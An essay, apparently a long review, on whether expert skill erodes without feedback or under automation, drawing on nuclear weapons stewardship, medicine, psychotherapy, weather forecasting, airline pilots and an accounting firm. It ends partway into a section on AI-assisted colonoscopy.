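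Probably nobody ever knew that the impurity was essential, although the article's title suggests that somebody once did and the knowledge was lost. If the original makers had known, they would presumably have listed the impurity as a requirement. If nobody knew, a retired technician could not have explained the problem either, though one might have avoided it by working in the old way. The Admiralty was in a similar position when it replaced lemons with limes. Fogbank is better evidence that people can depend on something in their own methods without knowing it than it is of lost tacit skill, which it is often used to illustrate.

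Accounts differ on how much NNSA had forgotten. GAO found that the agency had lost the knowledge because it kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. In answers that appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA flatly denied this but admitted that retirements had complicated the restart. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Some records survived, since the staff used them to rebuild the process, but they lacked some important information.

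Bad management was also responsible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that it did at least as much harm as the lack of trained people, and GAO noted that the facility's late opening matched the delay in the programme almost exactly. The staff would still have had to relearn the process under better management, which would mainly have given them more time to do it.

### Replacing the missing test

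The defence act for fiscal year 1994 created the Stockpile Stewardship Program, the national effort to maintain the weapons without nuclear testing. The programme is almost as old as the halt in testing, and it is an unusually deliberate attempt to preserve expert knowledge after its main source of feedback has gone.

As part of the programme, staff can do experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, such as taking weapons apart, studying how materials age, and testing components. These experiments provide real feedback, and are presumably how NNSA discovered that its first Fogbank was unusable. But some of what matters happens only during a nuclear explosion, so the laboratories have to calculate it.

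They check those calculations against old tests. Even before 1992, designers refused to use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests, and those results have become more valuable now that nobody is adding to them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024) describes work to digitise the weapons data in the laboratory's archive.

The substitute for Fogbank shows how much more the laboratories came to trust simulation. In 2000 Los Alamos could not use its models to show conclusively that the substitute would behave like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough for Los Alamos to plan to certify the substitute by the end of 2009. Confidence had grown without any new nuclear tests, though it may well have reflected real progress, since computers and experiments had both improved. But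 confidence also grew between 1958 and 1961, and that confidence turned out to be misplaced.

Old tests are also an imperfect check because designers adjusted their codes to fit them, so a good fit is partly the result of the adjustment. The tests involved weapons as they were then. Designers now need to know how those weapons would behave after decades of ageing and repair, and a code could match every old test and still get that wrong.

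Each year, the laboratory directors also formally assess whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether the country needs to test again. Experts have to put their judgments in writing, and others get a chance to object. Like an oral examination, though, the assessment will probably miss a mistaken assumption that all the experts share.

The laboratories have also had to change how they train designers, since newcomers can no longer check their predictions against new nuclear tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves and shares knowledge, including a new approach to teaching weapons work. In principle, a teacher could hide the result of an old test and ask a trainee to predict it. The trainee would get real feedback, but little practice at noticing when a code is wrong, because the codes already fit the old results.

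The programme has had some success. Staff eventually learned to make Fogbank, and NNSA delivered the last of the refurbished W76 warheads in 2018. The refurbishment of the B61 bomb went less well. GAO found that NNSA finished on schedule only after the military had cut the number of bombs by about two-thirds, and that the bombs still did not meet all the objectives. NNSA had tried to make a new material for them, failed, and reused the old material.

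These results show that the laboratories can still solve hard manufacturing problems when they can inspect the product, but not whether today's designers are as good as their predecessors at judging how a whole weapon would perform. NNSA says the new Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than" the original and has checked the material against its design requirements, but nobody has exploded a warhead that contains it.

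The last designers with experience of testing are now old. Someone who finished a doctorate at 27 and had worked for five years by 1992, just long enough to become useful, would be about 66 today. In the mid-1990s a senior figure at Los Alamos imagined an inspection team, twenty years later, noticing that a stored weapon looked different and calling the laboratory to ask whether it would still work, and questioned whether the team could rely on the answer. More than thirty years have now passed since testing stopped, and most of the people who would answer that question have never seen a test.

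## Judgement with and without known outcomes: doctors, therapists and weather forecasters

A weather forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain finds out tomorrow whether it rained. The United States has not test-exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapons designers get no comparable feedback on whole weapons. Doctors and psychotherapists are in between. They see how some of their patients do, but a patient who never comes back may have recovered, given up or gone to somebody else. Forecasters, doctors and therapists all judge uncertain cases from incomplete evidence, so comparing them is one way to test how much skill depends on feedback.

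### When experience leads to good judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and then acted on it, mostly with good results. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he stayed sure even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless.

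After several years of discussion, Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. There must be stable relationships between identifiable signs and what happens next. The professional must also have had a proper chance to learn those relationships, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at recognising a favourable bet. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity, so no amount of feedback would produce much skill at it.

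Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses relied on by asking them about particular cases. Some of the signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then wrote a training programme for new nurses, so at least some of this tacit knowledge could be put into words.

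The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and people who pay attention learn the right lesson, from wicked ones, where feedback misleads them. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease. The Royal Navy also got misleading feedback when its crews stayed healthy on short steamship voyages, which seemed to confirm that its lime juice prevented scurvy.

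Professions are rarely good or bad at every kind of judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Physicians and nurses appeared on both lists because they did some tasks well and others badly. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than at predicting hail. This comparison is useful because the forecasters and their training are the same, though hail may simply be harder to predict.

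### Whether doctors get worse with experience

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 59 articles that compared doctors' performance with their age or years in practice. In 32 of the 62 sets of results, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. In only two sets did they do better on at least one measure and worse on none. In two more, performance rose in the early years and then fell.

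| What the researchers measured | Sets of results | Sets in which experienced doctors did worse on all or some measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health | 7 | 4 |

These numbers are weaker evidence that doctors' skill decays than they seem, because most of the studies compared older and younger doctors at a single point in time. Such studies can't show whether the older doctors had ever been better.

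The knowledge tests are the clearest case. Three of the twelve, published between 1987 and 1991, were about HIV. A doctor who trained in the 1960s could not have forgotten the facts about AIDS, because nobody knew them then. In another study, of heart attacks, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine as a precaution, which trials had discredited. An older doctor who still favoured lidocaine may have accurately remembered what they learned in medical school. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire their "toolkits" in training and don't update them regularly, which is closer to obsolescence than to skill decay.

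Seeing patients die didn't correct the older doctors, because a doctor can know every outcome and still learn very little from them. Suppose a drug raises the death rate after a heart attack from 10% to 11%. Researchers would need about 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of evidence, which is far more than one doctor will ever treat. Somebody has to pool the cases, as Blane did when he counted scurvy across the fleet.

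Patient deaths are a better measure of skill than knowledge tests, but older doctors may get sicker patients. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, largely avoided this problem by studying doctors who treated whichever patients arrived during their shifts. They compared 18,854 doctors with colleagues in the same hospital, over 736,537 admissions. Among patients of doctors under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days. The figure was 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those of 60 and over (MDLinx, *Are older doctors wiser?*).

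This finding is harder to dismiss than a quiz about HIV, but doctors over 60 are older and also trained earlier, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Tsugawa and colleagues found that age made no difference among doctors who treated large numbers of patients. Constant practice may have maintained their skill, and may also have forced them to keep up with new treatments. Another possibility is that better doctors were more likely to stay busy.

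Following the same doctors over time avoids part of the problem. *Association of hospitalist years of experience with mortality* (2018) tracked 3,860 hospital doctors from their first year in the job. In that year 10.50% of their patients died within 30 days, and in the second year 9.97% did. The rate changed little after that. So doctors seem to learn something important early on and then level off. The study followed doctors who stayed in the job for at least four years, and did not measure what happens after thirty years.

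In surgery, however, Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, found that older doctors' patients generally had lower mortality, while the three studies of non-surgical care tended to favour younger doctors. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) similarly found that safety improved with experience, particularly in surgery, but found no clear link between experience and the overall quality of care.

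Feedback is one possible explanation, since a surgeon often sees a mistake within minutes. But surgeons with poor results may also leave the profession early, and senior surgeons may be able to choose easier operations. Heybati and colleagues rated seven of the 17 studies they reviewed as having a severe or critical risk of bias, and two of the surgical studies in the 2005 review had instead found higher mortality among the patients of surgeons who had practised for longer.

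A better test of lost skill would give older doctors problems whose correct answers have not changed since they trained. Choudhry and colleagues noted that experienced doctors might be better at diagnosis or at complicated cases, but that nobody had assessed this rigorously.

### What happens when doctors get feedback

Researchers can also test feedback by giving it to some clinicians and not to others. In "audit and feedback", someone measures a clinician's practice, compares it with a standard and reports the result to the clinician. The latest Cochrane review, by Ivers and colleagues (2025), covers 292 randomised studies. On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the desired practice by about six percentage points.

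Because the studies are randomised, they are much better evidence about cause than any comparison of old and young doctors. They show that feedback has a modest effect on what clinicians do, but not that clinicians lose skill without it.

The feedback in these trials is also usually about whether doctors followed a guideline, such as one on prescribing, and not whether their diagnosis was correct or the patient recovered. Following a good guideline helps patients, but an audit of compliance won't reveal that a guideline is wrong. In 1870, an inspector could have found every navy ship issuing its lime-juice ration correctly, even though the juice did little to prevent scurvy.

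### Therapists who could see their results

Psychotherapists have a particularly hard time learning from experience. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would improve somewhat without treatment, and the therapist can easily attribute the improvement to the therapy. Patients may also be too polite to say that therapy isn't working. *Enhancing treatment outcome of patients at risk of treatment failure* describes an experiment in which 40 therapists predicted which of their 550 patients would get worse. Forty patients got worse, and the therapists had identified one of them.

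Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), tracked 170 therapists at an American university counselling centre as they gained experience. Their 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and daily lives before each session. The researchers measured each patient's improvement in standard deviations (d). Unlike in the studies of skill decay, a positive d here means that the patient got better. The average was 0.94, about as good as in clinical trials. It fell by 0.012 with each additional year of a therapist's experience, which the researchers translate into one fewer successful outcome for every 148 patients.

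The decline was statistically significant and held up under many checks, including adjustments for how ill the patients were at the start and how many the therapist was seeing. But it was tiny, and if it continued for ten years, the average d would still be about 0.82. About 39% of the therapists had results that tended to improve, and more experienced therapists lost slightly fewer patients after the first session or two. The main finding is that therapists on average did not get better, not that they lost their skill. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in Germany in *Does practice really make perfect?* and largely found no relationship in either direction.

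The therapists at the centre in the American study could look up their patients' scores at any time, so the study doesn't prove that therapists stagnate because they get no feedback, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The therapists were free to use the scores as they saw fit, and the study doesn't show how many did. Access to the scores evidently wasn't enough to make them improve, much as Kahneman had stayed confident despite the training school's figures.

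A companion study, *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement* (Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, 2016), suggests that the missing element might be training built around outcomes. The Canadian agency it studied measured outcomes routinely and built regular consultation and planned practice around them. Over seven years, 153 therapists treated 5,128 patients there, and the therapists' results improved by about 0.034 standard deviations a year, which is also a small change but in the opposite direction.

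The comparison suggests that therapists improve when they have to act on their results. That may well be right, but the agency had no control group, and it differed from the counselling centre in its staff, patients and management. Both studies followed therapists for less than five years on average. In 2022, another team repeated an earlier study and did not confirm its finding that therapists who spent more time on learning got better results, according to *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

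*Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) describes an English NHS service where managers first made their own changes and then introduced individual feedback for therapists. Patients' results improved and the differences between therapists shrank. Because the changes came one after another in a single service, it's hard to tell how much the feedback contributed.

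### How forecasters check their probabilities

Weather forecasters are the usual example of a profession with good feedback. The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since 1965. After a forecaster gives a probability, a rain gauge shows within a day or so whether it rained, and the forecaster makes another forecast the next day.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. To check this, one sorts the forecasts by the probability given and counts how often it rained in each group. Here is an invented record of 100 days:

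| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| 40% | 25 | 11 | 44% |
| 80% | 25 | 19 | 76% |

To get a single figure, square the gap between the stated and observed frequencies in each group, weight it by the number of days, and take the average:

calibration error = [50 × (0.10 − 0.08)² + 25 × (0.40 − 0.44)² + 25 × (0.80 − 0.76)²] ÷ 100 = 0.001

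A perfect score is zero. This forecaster is very close, and with so few days in each group the remaining gaps could easily be luck.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. It rained on 34 of the 100 days, so somebody who said "34%" every morning would have had a calibration error of zero, but their forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better. The forecaster in the table scores 0.145, and the one who always says 34% scores 0.224.

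Real forecasters do well on the calibration test. In *Can Weather Forecasters Formulate Reliable Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature?*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) examined thousands of rain forecasts from Chicago and found that the observed frequencies closely matched the stated probabilities.

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked doctors how likely it was that patients with a cough had pneumonia. The doctors did much worse than weather forecasters do. Most of the patients they considered most likely to have pneumonia did not have it. Some of this may have been caution, because missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and forecasters have less reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

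The contrast fits the idea that feedback produces good judgement, but it can't prove it, because forecasters differ from doctors in other ways. They state probabilities every day as part of the job, their services score their forecasts, and they had computer guidance even in the 1970s. Forecasters do show that people can learn to put accurate numbers on their uncertainty under these conditions.

### What forecasters add to the machines

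Computers often outdid professional judgement long before modern AI. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which simple formulas or other mechanical methods did better than the professionals in 63 and worse in eight. They attribute this to environments where the signs predict outcomes only weakly, because a formula applies weak signs more consistently than people do. Machines have also been catching up with weather forecasters, who had excellent feedback.

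In 1977, Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist in the US National Weather Service, warned of "meteorological cancer" in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*. He meant that forecasters would stop practising meteorology and increasingly just pass on what the computer produced. Kahneman and Klein similarly worry that people who supervise algorithms tend to become passive and less vigilant. This is part of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag.

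Nearly four decades later, *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compared official American forecasts with the computer models behind them. For heavy rain one day ahead, forecasters still improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40%, and on the leading European model by 5% to 15%. They also improved on the standard statistical guidance for temperature, especially when they changed it by a lot. But they did not beat the best guidance available, which combined many model runs and corrected them for known errors.

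Since then AI has improved forecasts further. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts three days ahead about as well as earlier models predicted two days ahead, and that the centre ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the centre's official ones for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

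Part of one season includes only a limited number of storms, so the size of the gap may change. Still, forecasters who had the model's output would apparently have predicted hurricane paths better by copying it. This is awkward for them, because the sensible response is to become the passive relay that Snellman feared. They do have some reasons not to copy a model, because they can't know in advance which one will do best this year, and the public would find it hard to act on an official forecast that jumps about with every new run.

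Forecasters' feedback also has a gap that is easy to overlook. The value that a forecaster adds is

value added = accuracy of the official forecast − accuracy of the machine's forecast alone

When this shrinks to zero, the machine may have improved while the forecaster stayed just as good, or the forecaster may have got worse. It's impossible to tell which from the daily results, because forecasters see the machine's guidance before they make the official forecast, so the results measure the person and the machine together. A forecaster's unaided performance could decline for years without the public noticing, if the official forecasts kept getting more accurate.

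None of the forecasting studies here measures unaided performance, so they can't settle whether Snellman was right about the loss of skill. Medicine has slightly more evidence, including one study of endoscopists before and after they got AI assistance. But Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the evidence that relying on AI does harm still comes from single studies or weak designs.

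Some forecasting jobs may need unaided skill much less than they used to. That skill matters mainly when the guidance is badly wrong and somebody has to notice. Kahneman and Klein regard recognising an unusual situation as a mark of real expertise, but such situations are rare, so forecasters get much less practice with them than with ordinary days.

Weather services could at least check easily whether the skill is fading. Forecasters could sometimes write down their own probabilities from the observations alone, before opening the guidance, and compare their Brier scores with those from earlier years. They would have the first results the next day.

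## Airline pilots and accountants under automation

Leonard Snellman warned in 1977 that weather forecasters would stop practising meteorology, and Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described much the same danger in industrial plants. Engineers tend to see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than ordinary operation because something has usually gone wrong already, but the machine now does the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice.

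An experienced plant operator can raise the temperature smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets it swinging. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner again, and will then have trouble telling whether a swinging temperature comes from a fault in the plant or from clumsy control.

Bainbridge thought operators would also lose their understanding of how the plant behaves, because people remember best what they use often. They would know less about its current state too. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has to act on very little information.

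Telling operators to watch more carefully doesn't solve this, because experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. To keep operators alert, managers sometimes made them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would hardly ever intervene. Bainbridge based her argument on scattered studies and didn't measure how much skill operators lost. Researchers have since tried to measure this loss in airline pilots.

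### Pilots with the automation switched off

In a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, a flight management computer navigates, and the flight director shows pilots which control movements to make when flying by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, fly a simulator with different combinations of these aids. A second pilot, working for the researchers, followed each pilot's instructions but gave no advice.

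Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever turned off all the aids to stay in practice, but most of the group still flew well by hand. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases without the autopilot or flight director and in 4 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they held their speed better without the flight director (2 errors in 32) than with it (12 in 32).

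The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer. All of them had learned this early in their training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it, three went below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They were losing track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

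The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. These are the numbers of pilots, out of 16, who did each thing:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off course or triggered a stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 (altitude) | 13 |
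| Heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 6 (heading) | 9 |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 (stall warning) | 15 |

Pilots found it easier to notice a fault than to deal with it. In the last test, nearly everyone followed the false airspeed until the control column shook to warn that the wings were about to lose lift. Half the pilots got no more than two of these warnings before they solved the problem, but the others got between four and thirteen. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling readings in their airline's refresher training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

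The pattern fits a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept their control skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures. It also fits the finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. But Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots had navigated when they were younger, and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost.

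Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. They suggest that pilots lose their skills if they let their thoughts drift instead of following the computer's work attentively. This may be right, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Boredom with the experiment might also have made some pilots both daydream and fly badly that day.

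### Recent practice and total experience

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reported less reassuring results on hand-flying. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach using only the basic instruments. Recent practice was a better predictor of accuracy than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, who land far more often.

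An earlier report, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, gives more detail on two groups at opposite extremes:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
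| Exceeded the limits for a licence test | 7 | 2 |

Nine failures alone are too few to prove much, but the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was also more than twice that of the first officers. But the captains were twenty years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole gap. The 2016 study helps because it compared captains and first officers on both kinds of route. The two studies probably share some pilots, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

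Casner's pilots may have looked better at hand-flying partly because of how the researchers recruited and scored them. They were volunteers, and Haslbeck and colleagues avoided volunteers because they expected skilled pilots to come forward more readily. Casner and colleagues also counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, which is a looser limit than the one for licensing. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation and found them below the standard for their licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Gillen's pilots had also rated their skills higher than their performance in the simulator warranted.

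So hand-flying probably does get worse without practice, though less than navigation and diagnosis do.

Haslbeck and colleagues also mention Air France flight 447 as a sign of poor manual flying. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One of the copilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. The accident shows that a professional crew can lose control of a flyable aircraft when the automation disconnects, but not that these pilots had lost a skill they once had. French investigators found that the copilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, which sounds more like never-skilling. One crash also can't show how common such failures are, or how many accidents automation prevents.

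### What regulators asked for and what they measured

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). It recommended that crews turn off the autopilot and fly by hand when they weren't busy, according to NBAA (2013), the American business aviation association. That April the European regulator, EASA, published a bulletin on the same subject, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), but noted that its recommendations were not mandatory.

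Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General examined the FAA's efforts. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), the Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who learned to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA had been recommending more manual practice, but it did not know how much pilots were getting and was poorly placed to find out.

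*Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that in May 2017 the FAA again urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more. The FAA's alert did not favour quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. That condition is reasonable but hard to meet if nobody records how often pilots fly by hand.

Airline pilots must meet a binding minimum of recent hands-on practice. As of 2026, the American rule barred them from serving on a type of aircraft unless they had made at least three takeoffs and landings in it within the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators have to meet a comparable requirement.

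The American minimum of three landings in 90 days is low. The long-haul captains in the simulator study averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90 if that month was typical. That is about three times the minimum, yet about a quarter of them exceeded the licensing limits. The rule also counts only takeoffs and landings, so it doesn't ensure that pilots practice navigating without the computer or working out which instrument is wrong, the skills that worried Casner and colleagues most.

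### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

Researchers found the best-known case from office work by chance. They were interviewing accountants at a Finnish firm about automation in general when several said they were struggling to do a task by hand that software used to do for them. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and published a longer analysis in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

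The task was to track the value of clients' buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, but in Finland it may deduct different amounts in its accounts and in its tax return. Suppose it deducts €20,000 in its accounts this year and €15,000 in its tax return. An accountant has to record the €5,000 difference against that machine and carry it forward. Otherwise, errors build up, and after a few years it is hard to find where they began. The law and the tax office's instructions give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

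The firm's software calculated both amounts, recorded the difference and filled in the tax forms. The 2018 paper says the firm used it for over a decade, and Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* repeated this in June 2026, but the 2023 analysis says the firm used it for seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

In 2015 managers replaced the old software with a general accounting system because they wanted the whole firm on one platform. The accountants now had to do the calculations in spreadsheets, but they often did not know how, and they did not know that some of the steps existed. The new system could have included the function that recorded the differences, but this was left out as a "luxury feature". When clients and the tax office began asking why the figures didn't match, it turned out that nobody had recorded the differences for two years. The firm had to hire consultants from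 the old software's supplier to repair the accounts. When a manager asked one of the accountants where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

While the software worked, nothing prompted anyone to check the accountants' skill. The tax office had stopped finding mistakes. When it asked a question, the software had usually already generated the answer, and one accountant recalled simply copying it into the reply. The supplier updated the program whenever the law changed, so training sessions on the law seemed relevant to the software rather than to the accountants. The software also provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely read them.

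Managers had seen some risk, so they made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. But they didn't test the others' knowledge or require them to attend courses. The accountant responsible for the teaching disliked the decision to drop the software and soon left the firm. The tax office had been giving feedback all along, but on the combined work of the accountants and the software, much as the accuracy of an official weather forecast reflects both the forecaster and the computer.

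### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of feedback loops. When a task is burdensome, people can do it attentively, get better at it and gradually find it easier. They can also hand it to software, which helps at once. The trouble is that the second solution weakens the first:

reliance on software → complacency → less attention to the work → less skill → a harder task → more reliance

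Managers' decisions create a similar loop. The software improves the firm's results, so managers see no reason to insist on training. Staff then pay less attention to the work, their skill declines, and the firm depends on the software even more. The researchers compare this to relieving tiredness with caffeine, which makes it easier to put off proper sleep.

The diagram fits what the accountants said, and other accountants who looked at it found it useful, but it is still an interpretation of interviews. Only four people at the firm had experienced the loss of skill themselves. They described it afterwards, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. The diagram's last step, in which declining skill drives further reliance on the software, may not have occurred until the firm tried to manage without it, because the task did not feel harder while the software was running.

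One of the accountants in the 2018 paper started doing this work after the firm had the software, so she had no manual skill to forget. She told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that it would be good to understand the basics, but that people hardly look into them once software does the job. Hers was a case of never-skilling, whereas a more senior colleague had been deskilled, but the two cases looked the same to the firm.

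The staff recovered their skill by studying the tax rules, taking courses that the managers now made compulsory, and writing manuals for one another. They also worked backwards from the old program's reports to learn how it did the calculations. By mid-2017 they were clearly improving. Recovery was probably much easier than it would have been a generation later, because the supplier still had people who understood the work and some of the firm's own staff had once done it by hand.

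It is debatable whether the accountants needed the skill. The firm could have kept the software, as they wanted. (Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators instead switched to manual control at night whenever managers weren't there to stop them.) One manager at the accounting firm valued the return to basics but thought profit margins were too thin for so much manual work. Still, the accountants were always legally responsible for the figures, even in the years when they couldn't have checked them.

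### Pilots and accountants compared

In both professions, people kept the simpler skills but lost their grasp of the whole task. The pilots could tune a radio beacon but forgot to descend, and the accountants could still keep ordinary accounts but didn't know a step was missing. This loss is hard to notice in oneself, because people don't feel unsure about a step they don't know exists.

Pilots are better protected against skill loss. They need a licence, the law requires recent practice, and those in the German simulator study had four simulator sessions a year. The accounting firm had no equivalent for this task. That may be why the pilots studied were rusty and sometimes confused but could mostly still fly, whereas the accountants needed outside help. The comparison is loose because the studies measured different things and the pilots had far more practice to begin with.

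Testing protects only the skills it covers. Airlines tested the pilots regularly, but many still struggled with false instrument readings. The accountants could have tested themselves with little effort by preparing one client's tax forms by hand each year and comparing them with the software's version.

Both sets of researchers recommend that people follow the machine's work more attentively. Casner and colleagues doubt that attention can improve much, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge had the same doubt thirty years earlier. Regular practice without the machine looks more promising, but the evidence comes from comparing pilots who happened to fly more often with those who flew less. None of these studies randomly assigned people to practise or not and then tested them years later.

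The professions also differ in how much time they have to recover. The accountants needed about two years to relearn their work and could call in consultants in the meantime, but a crew that loses its airspeed readings may have only a few minutes.

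## Colonoscopy with and without AI

The pilots and accountants had relied on automation for years before researchers saw them work without it, and nobody had measured their skill beforehand. Endoscopy clinics often record what each doctor finds, so researchers can compare the same doctors before and after they start using AI. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether AI weakens the skills of working experts.

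### What doctors find and what they miss

In a colonoscopy, a specialist (an endoscopist) passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist is looking partly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of how well a doctor does this is

adenoma detection rate = examinations that find at least one adenoma ÷ all examinations

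Guidelines recommend an adenoma detection rate of at least 25%, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients, since men and older people have more adenomas.

Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, meaning any growth. The doctor decides whether each one is a polyp. The software can't flag what the camera hasn't shown, so the doctor still has to look behind every fold.

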